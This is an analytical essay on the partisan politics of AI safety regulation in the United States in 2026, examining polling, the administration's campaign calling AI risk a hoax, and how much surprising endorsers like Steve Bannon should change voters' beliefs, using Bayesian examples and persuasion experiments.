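Majorities in both parties want more regulation, so the claim that only Democrats agree with the advocates is wrong. The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. AIPI introduced the safety review as something "some White House officials" were considering, and some Republicans may have supported it because they trust a Republican White House. The statement about AI smarter than humans mentioned no officials and drew equal support from the two parties. But it came without a counterargument, and people tend to agree with a statement when they hear only one side.

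Voters in both parties back testing and guardrails, but the surveys do not show that they back a halt, which some advocates want. When AIPI asked people to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory safety measures, only 26 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans chose the ban.

Pew's question measures trust in whoever currently runs the government. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Republican distrust had fallen to 61 percent and Democratic distrust had risen to 74 percent. A Democrat who distrusts Trump's regulators may still want strict rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how much either party supports regulation.

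Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the broadest evidence that opinion on AI does not follow ideology. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about it. Whether respondents placed themselves on the left or the right made no significant difference to their answers.

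Lundgren and Tallberg then ran an experiment on the kind of regulation people prefer. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and left-right ideology did not change these preferences either.

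This result has limits as evidence about American politics. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and the finding on ideology pools seven countries, so a difference within one country could be missed. Left-right ideology also differs from party loyalty. Above all, the invented proposals had no sponsors, so the experiment shows what people prefer before any politician has told them which side a proposal is on.

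### The administration's campaign of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump wrote in a series of posts that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

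One of Trump's arguments conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, the executives are asking for something against their own interests, and Sacks is wrong that Anthropic would gain from the rules.

Other officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was also casting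 effective altruists as the enemy in its online memes.

The following week, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", where "shrimp" refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo also names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network.

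Some of the ties are real. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and Scribner cites reporting by Time that found deep links between effective altruism and Anthropic's early staff and funders. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement. But even if every name in the memo were correct, the memo would show only who some of the advocates are. Someone who finds concern for shrimp absurd can still want a company to test its model before releasing it.

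Effective altruism has critics on the left as well. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy", and dismissed their views on AI safety too. A conservative endorsement of AI safety might reassure someone who shares the Trump administration's view that effective altruism is a left-wing project, but it would do little for a reader who agrees with Gyauch-Lewis that it is a tool of the rich, since many conservatives are rich too.

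### What polls showed afterwards

Forlini writes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll cannot show whether the campaign had an effect, because Politico published it on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, and some or all of the respondents may have answered before the posts.

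*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, after the posts. 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Republicans had not simply adopted Trump's position within two days. While 77 percent of them approved of his performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure about it.

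Later polls had similar results. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that most voters wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

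Navigator Research's survey of 1–5 October is more useful for detecting change, because it repeated a question from December 2025 and September about whether people viewed AI favourably or unfavourably. Among Republicans, the favourable share was 17 points above the unfavourable share in December, one point below it in September, and 15 points above it in October. Republicans may have followed Trump, since they came to view AI more favourably in the weeks when he was calling the danger a hoax.

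The timing does not prove that he caused the change. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had filled the news in the first half of September, and the fear they caused may have faded. The improvement was also not confined to Republicans. Over the same month, the balance of opinion moved 10 points in AI's favour among all Americans and 16 points among Republicans, and differences of this size between subgroups can arise by chance. Trump also held a summit with AI companies that led to a voluntary accord, but 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order he signed there. Even a lasting change in Republicans' feelings about AI would not show that they had turned against regulating it, because people can like a technology and still want rules for it.

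### How voters who agree can still divide

Parties can divide over an issue even when their voters want much the same thing. Most people have little time to study AI policy, so they may want AI to be safe without knowing whether a particular bill is good. When a politician they trust calls the bill a Democratic trick or a gift to China, Republican voters can oppose it and still want AI to be safe. Republican legislators who liked the bill then worry about a challenger in their next primary, and some drop their support. Reporters cover the vote as a fight between the parties, and more voters learn which side they are supposed to be on.

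Democrats who dislike Trump may also become more worried about AI because he calls the worry a hoax, which would widen the partisan gap even if no Republican changed their mind. Ordinary polls cannot easily separate these reactions to party cues from the influence of events, so researchers use experiments to study them.

AI already looks more divisive when a survey question names politicians. In Annenberg's survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. When asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The two questions differ in more than the names, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the 65-point gap was the smallest of the survey's eight issues, and Annenberg suggests that AI may be too new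 for settled party lines.

Competition with China could divide voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the Politico poll found Americans split on whether to reduce the risk by slowing down if that means falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to put staying ahead first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar difference in the AP-NORC poll, in which Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to environmental harm. Voters may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what they would give up to make it safer.

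Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party is better equipped to handle AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and roughly three in ten on each side trust neither party. Because party loyalty on the issue is still weak, politicians could lead opinion in either direction, and an unexpected supporter could matter before party positions become fixed.

### The opponents as a faction

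Advocates can make the same charge against their opponents. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes the alliance behind Trump's AI policy as an "unlikely marriage of convenience" between his political movement and Silicon Valley. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the conference of Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia would lose chip sales if AI development slowed.

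The alliance's position is also unpopular. In AIPI's June survey, only 8 percent of likely voters, and 9 percent of Republicans, preferred no regulation of AI developers to mandatory guardrails. Approval of Trump's handling of AI varied from 19 to 33 percent in the September and October polls, partly because some polls recorded far more undecided respondents.

These opponents are better described as a faction than as a party. Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, and many Republican voters disagree with the White House about AI. But the 8 percent in AIPI's poll understates the opponents' support, because the "no regulation" option held only users, not developers, responsible for illegal uses. Few of the leading opponents ask for that, and more voters might accept the product liability that Sacks prefers or the single federal standard that Leading the Future publicly supports.

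## What makes an ally unlikely, and what the endorsement proves

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) treated the pairing as a sign that AI is disrupting traditional political alliances. The Future of Life Institute organised the day-long event to make Congress act faster. In March it had issued 33 principles for what it calls a pro-human movement. The principles include keeping humans in charge of AI and holding AI companies accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

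Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the other speakers on the programme were almost as mixed. They included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar, a teachers' union president, two Hollywood actors, a Catholic archbishop, an evangelical leader and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier. An observer could conclude that people who agree on so little else must have a good reason to agree on this, or only that the institute is well connected.

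### Distance, cost and independence

An unlikely ally is an endorser whose known politics or interests would lead observers to expect silence or opposition. Three tests help decide who qualifies.

Distance is how far the endorser is from the cause's usual supporters. Many of AI safety's supporters are researchers, effective altruists and left-leaning professionals, so a nationalist broadcaster like Bannon is far from them. Distance depends on the issue in question. Sanders disagrees with Bannon on most subjects, but he has attacked large corporations for decades, so most people would expect him to call for restraining AI companies.

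An endorser can lose money, office, friends or an audience by speaking. A politician whose voters already want regulation loses nothing by demanding it, even alongside unlikely allies. Blackburn's position was more awkward because the president had just dismissed the danger and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety.

An endorsement is independent if the endorser would have taken the same position without the campaign. A procured endorsement is less independent because the side that benefits has recruited, paid for or organised it. Inviting someone to speak is a mild form of procurement. Paying them is more serious, and paying them secretly is worse still because listeners cannot take the payment into account.

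These tests separate unlikely allies from other useful supporters. An expert's endorsement matters because the expert knows more than the audience. Geoffrey Hinton's signature on the 2023 extinction statement is valuable for that reason, although nobody is now surprised when he signs such a document. Celebrities are useful because they bring attention, but they aren't necessarily unlikely allies. Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the two actors at the assembly, had already advocated stronger controls on AI, so their attendance was no surprise either.

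Converts pass the distance test when they change sides, but gradually stop passing it. Observers learn something the first time a conservative broadcaster demands limits on AI, but by the tenth time they expect it. Before the assembly, Bannon told Axios that "the Oligarchs" had "lied from the beginning" about the dangers of acceleration. That does not sound like a man who had just changed his mind, so his appearance was less informative than his first statement on the subject.

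A co-partisan messenger belongs to the audience's party, whether or not they are a likely supporter of the cause. Bannon is both an unlikely ally and a co-partisan messenger when he addresses Trump's voters, while a Republican consultant hired by a campaign to address them is only a co-partisan messenger.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined the two ideas in the term "surprising validators". Benton's *Breaking Up the Echo* summarises his argument that people tend to dismiss information that contradicts their convictions, but may reconsider if it comes from a source they identify with, thinking "if someone like that disagrees with me, maybe I had better rethink". Glaeser and Sunstein's *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?* explains why balanced reporting often fails to have this effect. Readers shown both sides of a case may reasonably believe the part that fits their views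 and treat the rest as false, or even as a sign of desperation. A validator they trust makes the unwelcome part harder to reject. But no one is a surprising validator for everybody. Bannon may be one for a Trump voter in Ohio, but his support may make a Democrat in Vermont trust a proposal less.

### Why advice against a known bias is informative

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert found that a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice should, under some conditions, consult advisers who are biased towards what she already believes, even if their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's. Suppose a mayor who loves building roads asks an equally keen engineer about a new bypass. The mayor learns little if the engineer recommends it, but if the engineer advises against it, the bypass must be bad enough to put off an enthusiast. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice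 is a good thing*, applied this reasoning to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives leaders a warning that a neutral adviser cannot.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work by modelling how much an adviser's bias matters. The adviser knows a project's value, and the voter knows only the adviser's leaning. Suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to +10. An enthusiast with a leaning of +8 will recommend any project worth more than −8, so the voter should expect a project the enthusiast recommends to be worth 1 on average. A sceptic with a leaning of −8 will recommend only projects worth more than +8, so the voter should expect a project the sceptic recommends to be worth 9 on average.

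The drawback of asking the sceptic is that the chance of a yes is only 10 percent, compared with 90 percent for the enthusiast. A policy maker who wants to learn whether a project suits her own aims should therefore choose an adviser who shares her leaning. If she also has to convince a reluctant parliament, Letterie and Swank find that she should choose an adviser who leans closer to the median member, whose vote decides the matter. She accepts a greater risk of hearing no because a yes will persuade more people.

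The best-known theory of unlikely allies concerns politicians in office. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) asked why parties sometimes carry out policies they are known for opposing. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, opened relations with communist China. In Argentina, Carlos Menem led the Peronists, who had long supported protectionism, but he privatised state companies and opened the economy to trade. His predecessor, from a more centrist party, had tried privatisation with little success, partly because Peronist trade unions fought it.

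In the working version of the article, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) explain such cases with a small game. With probability *p*, conditions in the country call for a right-wing policy that would benefit a majority. They call for a left-wing policy with the same probability, and for neither with probability 1 − 2*p*. The politician in office knows which is true, but the voters do not. A left-wing politician proposes a left-wing policy when conditions call for one, but also when they call for neither, because he likes such policies anyway. He proposes a right-wing policy only when the case for it is strong enough to overcome his preference.

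Voters who understand this can infer conditions from the proposal. If a left-wing politician proposes a right-wing policy, they can be certain that conditions call for it. If he proposes a left-wing policy, the probability that conditions call for it is only *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.2, this probability is 0.25, so the voters reject the proposal. The politician then cannot get a left-wing policy approved even when the country needs it.

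This result holds only if the politician's bias is strong enough to distort his proposals in ordinary times but weak enough for a real need to override it. If no evidence could move an ideologue, something other than evidence must explain his sudden change of position. The country must also rarely need the policy that voters distrust, with *p* below one third, because otherwise voters would accept it from anyone.

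Cukierman and Tommasi support the theory by comparing 13 market reforms that other economists had collected. Right-wing governments carried out only three, and two of those governments were military dictatorships, which did not need voters' approval. The sample is small, and Margaret Thatcher, who privatised much of British industry as a Conservative, is an obvious exception.

Two of the assumptions fit Nixon and Menem much better than they fit Bannon. A president has secret reports and expert staff, whereas Bannon knows no more about the inside of an AI model than many of his listeners. A president who proposes a policy is also committed to it and will take the blame if it fails, while a speaker at a rally commits himself to very little. Bannon's support can show that the public arguments convinced someone who had political reasons to resist them, which is weaker evidence than a president's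 private knowledge would be.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader with a similar problem. The leader can consult a politically aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. Conservatives who want to learn about AI have roughly this choice between Bannon and the head of an AI company.

A surprising endorsement also helps only with certain kinds of disagreement. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, on which everyone could potentially agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they cannot. An example of the first kind is whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But whether people should ever build a mind superior to their own is partly a question of values, and someone who thinks they should has no reason to change their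 mind just because an archbishop disagrees.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far evidence should change a belief. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a proposed AI law serves the public, or odds of 3 to 7. When someone endorses the law, the voter multiplies these odds by the endorsement's likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

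| Who endorses the law | Chance of endorsing if it serves the public | Chance of endorsing if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Voter's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usual supporter | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| A distant figure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.72 |
| A distant figure, with a 20% chance of procurement | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| A distant figure with a shared grievance | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.34 |

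The usual supporter endorses nearly every AI safety law, good or bad, so the endorsement hardly changes the voter's belief. The distant figure endorses few laws of either kind, but is six times as likely to endorse a good law as a bad one. That endorsement raises the voter's odds that the law is good from 3:7 to 18:7, which is a rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.72. Rarely endorsing laws is not enough by itself, because someone who endorsed a few laws at random would also surprise people, but would give them no information about whether those laws were good.

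With the same numbers, a usual supporter's refusal to endorse the law should lower the voter's belief that the law is good from 0.30 to about 0.13, because such a person refuses to endorse bad laws three times as often as good ones. A distant figure's refusal would lower it only to 0.24. An AI safety group's opposition to an AI safety bill is therefore more informative than its support, as Calvert's reasoning predicts.

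The third row allows for a 20 percent chance that the campaign procured the endorsement and would have obtained it whatever the law's merits. The chance of an endorsement is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44 if the law is good, and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it is bad. The endorsement loses most of its value as evidence because the distant figure seldom endorses a law unprompted, so the campaign would have procured about two thirds of the endorsements that the voter sees. Even a 5 percent chance of procurement would lower the voter's belief from 0.72 to 0.60. Opponents therefore gain a good deal if listeners merely suspect an arrangement. David Sacks encouraged that suspicion when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

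An ally may endorse a law because of a shared grievance, most obviously a dislike of large technology firms, that has nothing to do with the argument about safety. In Shepard and Birnbaum's *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (2026), Sanders and Bannon both attack AI billionaires for moving too quickly. Someone who wants to weaken those billionaires might support almost any law the billionaires dislike. The endorsement is sincere and unpaid, but it is weak evidence of the law's quality, and the voter's belief rises only to 0.34.

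A grievance may not be separate from the safety argument. The Future of Life Institute's declaration treats the concentration of power as one of AI's dangers, and a person who fears that a few owners will control a very powerful technology has a safety argument, even if it sounds like resentment. Sanders and Bannon also both warned at the assembly that AI carries potentially catastrophic risks. The fourth row is therefore probably too harsh on them, and the second row is probably too generous.

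Voters will also disagree about the numbers. A Democrat who thinks Bannon usually favours bad laws might put his chance of endorsing a good one at 0.20 and a bad one at 0.40. Bannon's support should then lower that voter's probability that the law serves the public from 0.30 to 0.18. Real listeners may not reason this way, and psychologists have run experiments on how people react to speakers with known biases.

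### Signatures from one organiser

If two distant figures endorse the law independently, the voter can multiply their likelihood ratios, six and six, to get 36, which raises the voter's belief to 0.94. Campaigners who count the names on a letter are in effect doing this calculation, which is correct only if the law's merits were the only shared influence on the signatories' decisions.

One organiser can be such a common factor. Suppose again that the chance of procurement is 20 percent. If two separate campaigns, with independent risks of procurement, each obtained one endorsement, belief would rise to 0.59. But if a single organiser had procured either both or neither, belief would rise only to 0.37, less than the 0.44 that one endorsement would justify. The second name then weakens the case because two rare endorsements are unlikely to occur together, and procurement explains them better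 than merit does. As the list grows, belief falls back towards its starting point of 0.30. This is an extreme case, since few organisers could procure everybody, but it shows why a long and varied list can deserve less trust than a short one.

An organiser can create a similar problem without paying anyone. Suppose a campaign invites 50 distant figures to support a bad law, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one will agree. If the campaign then announces only that it has found an unexpected supporter, the voter's belief that the law is good should rise to 0.32, the same as for a usual supporter. The voter would learn much more from the number of refusals, because a good law would win about 15 of the 50 and a bad one two or three. Campaigns almost never publish their refusals. In Letterie and Swank's model, by contrast, the policy maker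 has to choose her adviser before she knows the adviser's answer, and a refusal ends the project.

A single institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly and chose the speakers. Sanders and Bannon express their views on AI in many other places, so the institute is more likely to have brought them together than to have shaped what they think. The speakers were also reacting to the same news. Coxon had resigned the week before, and company heads had called for a slowdown that weekend. If this news exaggerated the danger, it could have misled all of them even without an organiser.

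The speakers also did not all endorse the same proposal. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon preferred executive action by Trump, saying legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". A statement broad enough for both to support is therefore poor evidence about any particular bill.

### One endorsement and two charges

The charges of partisanship and capture against AI safety advocates are separate from the claim that a law serves the public, and each charge needs its own likelihood ratio. The same endorsement can therefore be strong evidence against the partisanship charge and almost none against the capture charge.

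Bannon's support for limits on AI is evidence against the claim that only Democrats care about AI safety. Suppose he would have a 30 percent chance of supporting limits if the cause had real support on both sides, and a 2 percent chance if it were purely a Democratic project. The likelihood ratio is then 15, so a voter who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of support on both sides at 94 percent. Bannon's shared grievance against billionaires does not weaken this evidence, because the claim is about who agrees with the advocates, and a conservative who agrees out of hatred for billionaires still agrees. The evidence would be weaker if he had been hired to agree, since his support would then not show what other conservatives think.

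Bannon's endorsement tells us little about whether the advocates' rules would help Anthropic by burdening its competitors. He has no special knowledge of compliance costs and would probably be about as likely to support the rules whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. His support may count slightly against the claim, because a man who detests AI companies has a reason to look for signs that they are using him. But sincere campaigners have often supported rules that made somebody else rich, a pattern economists call "bootleggers and Baptists".

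An endorsement helps against the capture charge only if the endorser understands the rules and would be likely to object if they favoured large firms. The founder of a small AI company who supported a law that bound the company would qualify, as would a competition lawyer who had studied the bill and took no money from the industry. Such people are less famous than Bannon and would attract less attention. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who attended the assembly, is better qualified than either headline speaker to judge whether a rule would entrench large firms, but attending an event does not amount to endorsing a bill.

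### Verdicts on five kinds of endorser

The table rates how strongly each endorser's support counts against each charge. The ratings are judgments and assume an American listener with no strong feelings about the endorser.

| Endorser | Against the capture charge | Against the partisanship charge |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Almost none | Strong |
| Bernie Sanders | Weak | None alone |
| The head of an AI company | None | Weak |
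| Jacob Coxon, a former employee | Moderate | None |
| An evangelical leader or a pope | Weak | Moderate |

Bannon is very unlike the usual supporters of AI safety, and he contradicted Trump the day after the president's "hoax" posts. The disagreement did him limited harm, however, because his preferred remedy would leave the decision to Trump. His support refutes the claim that no one on the right agrees with the advocates, but one broadcaster's support doesn't show how many other conservatives agree with him.

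Sanders fails the distance test because a left-wing senator is expected to want to regulate rich companies. Almost all the surprise in the pairing comes from Bannon. Sanders's endorsement is more useful with left-wing listeners who suspect that AI safety is a project of Silicon Valley's elite. They may reason that he would not knowingly help such a project. But he could do so unknowingly, which is why the rating is only weak.

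The head of a frontier AI company knows far more than either politician, and Cukierman and Tommasi's theory requires such knowledge. But Dario Amodei's support cannot count against the capture charge, because we would expect it if the charge were true. He is also not independent of the campaign, because Anthropic has given money to Public First Action. Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have bound his own company, is a partial exception. Agreement among company heads with different political friends is weak evidence against the partisanship charge.

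Coxon had the most to lose of the five, since he left Anthropic before his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. This counts against the theory that warnings are advertising, because he gave up his share of whatever the advertising might earn. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and a warning about Anthropic alone might have raised its value, but he accused OpenAI too, which put that equity at risk.

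Coxon's testimony is limited, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. paddo adds that Anthropic's alignment lead, who publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of human extinction this decade at over 10 percent. Support from inside the company makes Coxon's account of what its staff believe more credible, but it also lets sceptics argue that he and the company were never really opponents.

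Jacob Coxon's independence is in dispute. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with prominent AI safety clients had booked his interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any third party. If the allegation is true, the campaign helped get him publicity, and his denial would damage his credibility on other matters, but he would still have given up his Anthropic shares. His politics played no part in the story, so his resignation is not evidence either way on whether AI safety is a partisan cause.

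The religious leaders on the programme were Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Evangelicals are among the most loyal Republican voters, so Kim's participation is evidence against the partisanship charge. It is weaker evidence than Bannon's because churches often comment on new technology without taking a party's side, and speaking about human dignity carries little risk for a church leader. The same would be true of a pope, who has more followers but belongs to no American party. Clergy have no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, so they are counterexamples to the claim that only the company's friends are worried. But their authority is on questions of value, and they have no special knowledge of whether a revenue threshold protects start-ups.

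## Experiments on messengers who speak against their own side

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a surprising endorsement should change a careful listener's mind, but real listeners may react differently. Psychologists have tested these reactions since the 1960s, and political scientists have more recently run experiments on endorsements of vaccines, climate technology and labour law. Most of these researchers measured whether people changed their minds about a policy or a product. AI safety advocates also need to know whether such endorsements stop people from believing that the advocates serve Anthropic or the Democrats.

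An endorsement can persuade people to support a policy without restoring their trust in the groups campaigning for it. Suppose a Trump voter hears Steve Bannon call for limits on AI. The voter might come to favour limits and still think that the groups campaigning for them are a front for Anthropic. Or the voter might conclude that someone has fooled Bannon, and think less of him and no better of the groups. A survey that measures only support for a bill would record the first reaction as a success and miss the voter's lower opinion of Bannon in the second.

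### Early experiments on speakers and their interests

In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. People read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

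A speaker with a bad reputation can therefore be convincing if he seems to have nothing to gain. But the criminal's interest was obvious, and nobody suggested to the readers that he might secretly profit from stronger courts. Critics such as David Sacks do suggest that Dario Amodei might secretly profit from what he advocates, and a listener who believes them no longer thinks Amodei is speaking against his own interest.

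In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. A listener who suspects *knowledge bias* thinks the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts. One who suspects *reporting bias* thinks the speaker is unwilling to state the facts honestly, perhaps because the audience wants to hear something else. In their experiment, people read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience had led readers to expect a defence of business. Readers also thought the speaker less sincere when he seemed only to be telling an audience what it wanted to hear.

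The capture charge is mainly an accusation of reporting bias, since it implies that Amodei knows what AI can do and says whatever pays. Critics of effective altruism more often allege knowledge bias, portraying its members as sincere people who have spent too long among others with the same fears. An ally helps most when free of the bias the listener suspects. Bannon did not learn about AI from Oxford philosophers, but he was addressing an audience that had come to hear warnings, which leaves room for reporting bias. Jacob Coxon gave up shares to speak, which makes reporting bias less likely, but he had spent three years in companies where many colleagues shared his fears, so a sceptic could still suspect knowledge bias.

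Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), they compared readers' voting intentions before and after newspapers published endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. Endorsements of the Democrat moved fewer readers when they came from left-leaning papers than when they came from neutral or right-leaning ones, and the reverse held for endorsements of the Republican. Voters apparently discounted endorsements they could have predicted. But people had chosen to read these papers, so the result may not extend to a surprising endorser whom the audience dislikes.

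### The Trump vaccine advertisement

By October 2021, 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Many Republican politicians had played down the disease, and Donald Trump had done little since leaving office to publicise his support for the vaccines. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether publicising his support would lead more people to get vaccinated.

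The researchers made a 27-second advertisement from news clips, most of them from Fox stations. In one clip, Trump recommends the vaccine to people who do not want it and adds that "a lot of those people voted for me, frankly". The researchers chose counties where less than half the population had received a vaccine, and randomly selected 1,014 of them to receive the advertisement on YouTube. They spent just under $100,000 and showed the advertisement 11.6 million times to about 6 million people, most often on the Fox News channel. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, but by then they had heard that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine.

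The researchers then compared official vaccination counts in these counties with counts in the counties they had left out. They estimated that the advertisement produced 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total. Each extra vaccination cost about $1, compared with about $24 in a Swedish trial of cash payments.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its one-tailed p-value is 0.097, so if the advertisement had no effect, an apparent increase at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, because they saw no way for the advertisement to reduce vaccinations. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.19, and the data would be compatible with anything from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. When the researchers measured vaccination rates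 and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was not significant even at the 10 percent level.

The advertisement seemed to work better where Trump had less support. The estimated effect was 259 vaccinations larger in counties where he had won less than 69.4 percent of the 2016 vote than in counties where he had won more, which implies little or no effect in his strongest counties. The researchers suggest that social pressure against the vaccine was greatest in very conservative places, where crowds had booed Trump himself for recommending it. But the two groups of counties differ in many other ways, and this comparison is also uncertain.

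Even if the effect is real, it may have nothing to do with surprise. Trump was an unexpected advocate of vaccination for many viewers, but he was also the leader of their party. In a survey the researchers ran in August and September 2021, 40 percent of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, while 23 percent had that much confidence in their own doctor's. They might have followed him even if they had always known his view. He was not clearly speaking against his interests either, because his administration had paid for the vaccines' rapid development and he wanted credit for it. Larsen and colleagues admit that they may just have made a good advertisement, and that one without a politician might have worked as well.

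To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed advertisements that tested surprise and party loyalty separately, such as one with a well-known opponent of vaccines who had no party ties and one with a Republican whom everyone knew to favour vaccines. The answer matters for AI because it affects how people might react to Bannon. If surprise persuades people, his support for AI limits might reassure independents and some Democrats as well as Republicans. If party loyalty persuades them, his support might move Republicans and drive Democrats away.

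### Endorsements that polarised or backfired

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from endorsements during the same pandemic. It reports ten experiments with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. Two tested endorsements, and the others tested official guidance, vaccine requirements or factual information. The researchers measured what people said they would do or what they thought about masks, whereas Larsen and colleagues counted vaccinations.

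In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take a safe and effective one. They told some respondents that a particular person or organisation had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who were likely to take it by 9 percentage points. It made Democrats less willing and strong Republicans somewhat more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

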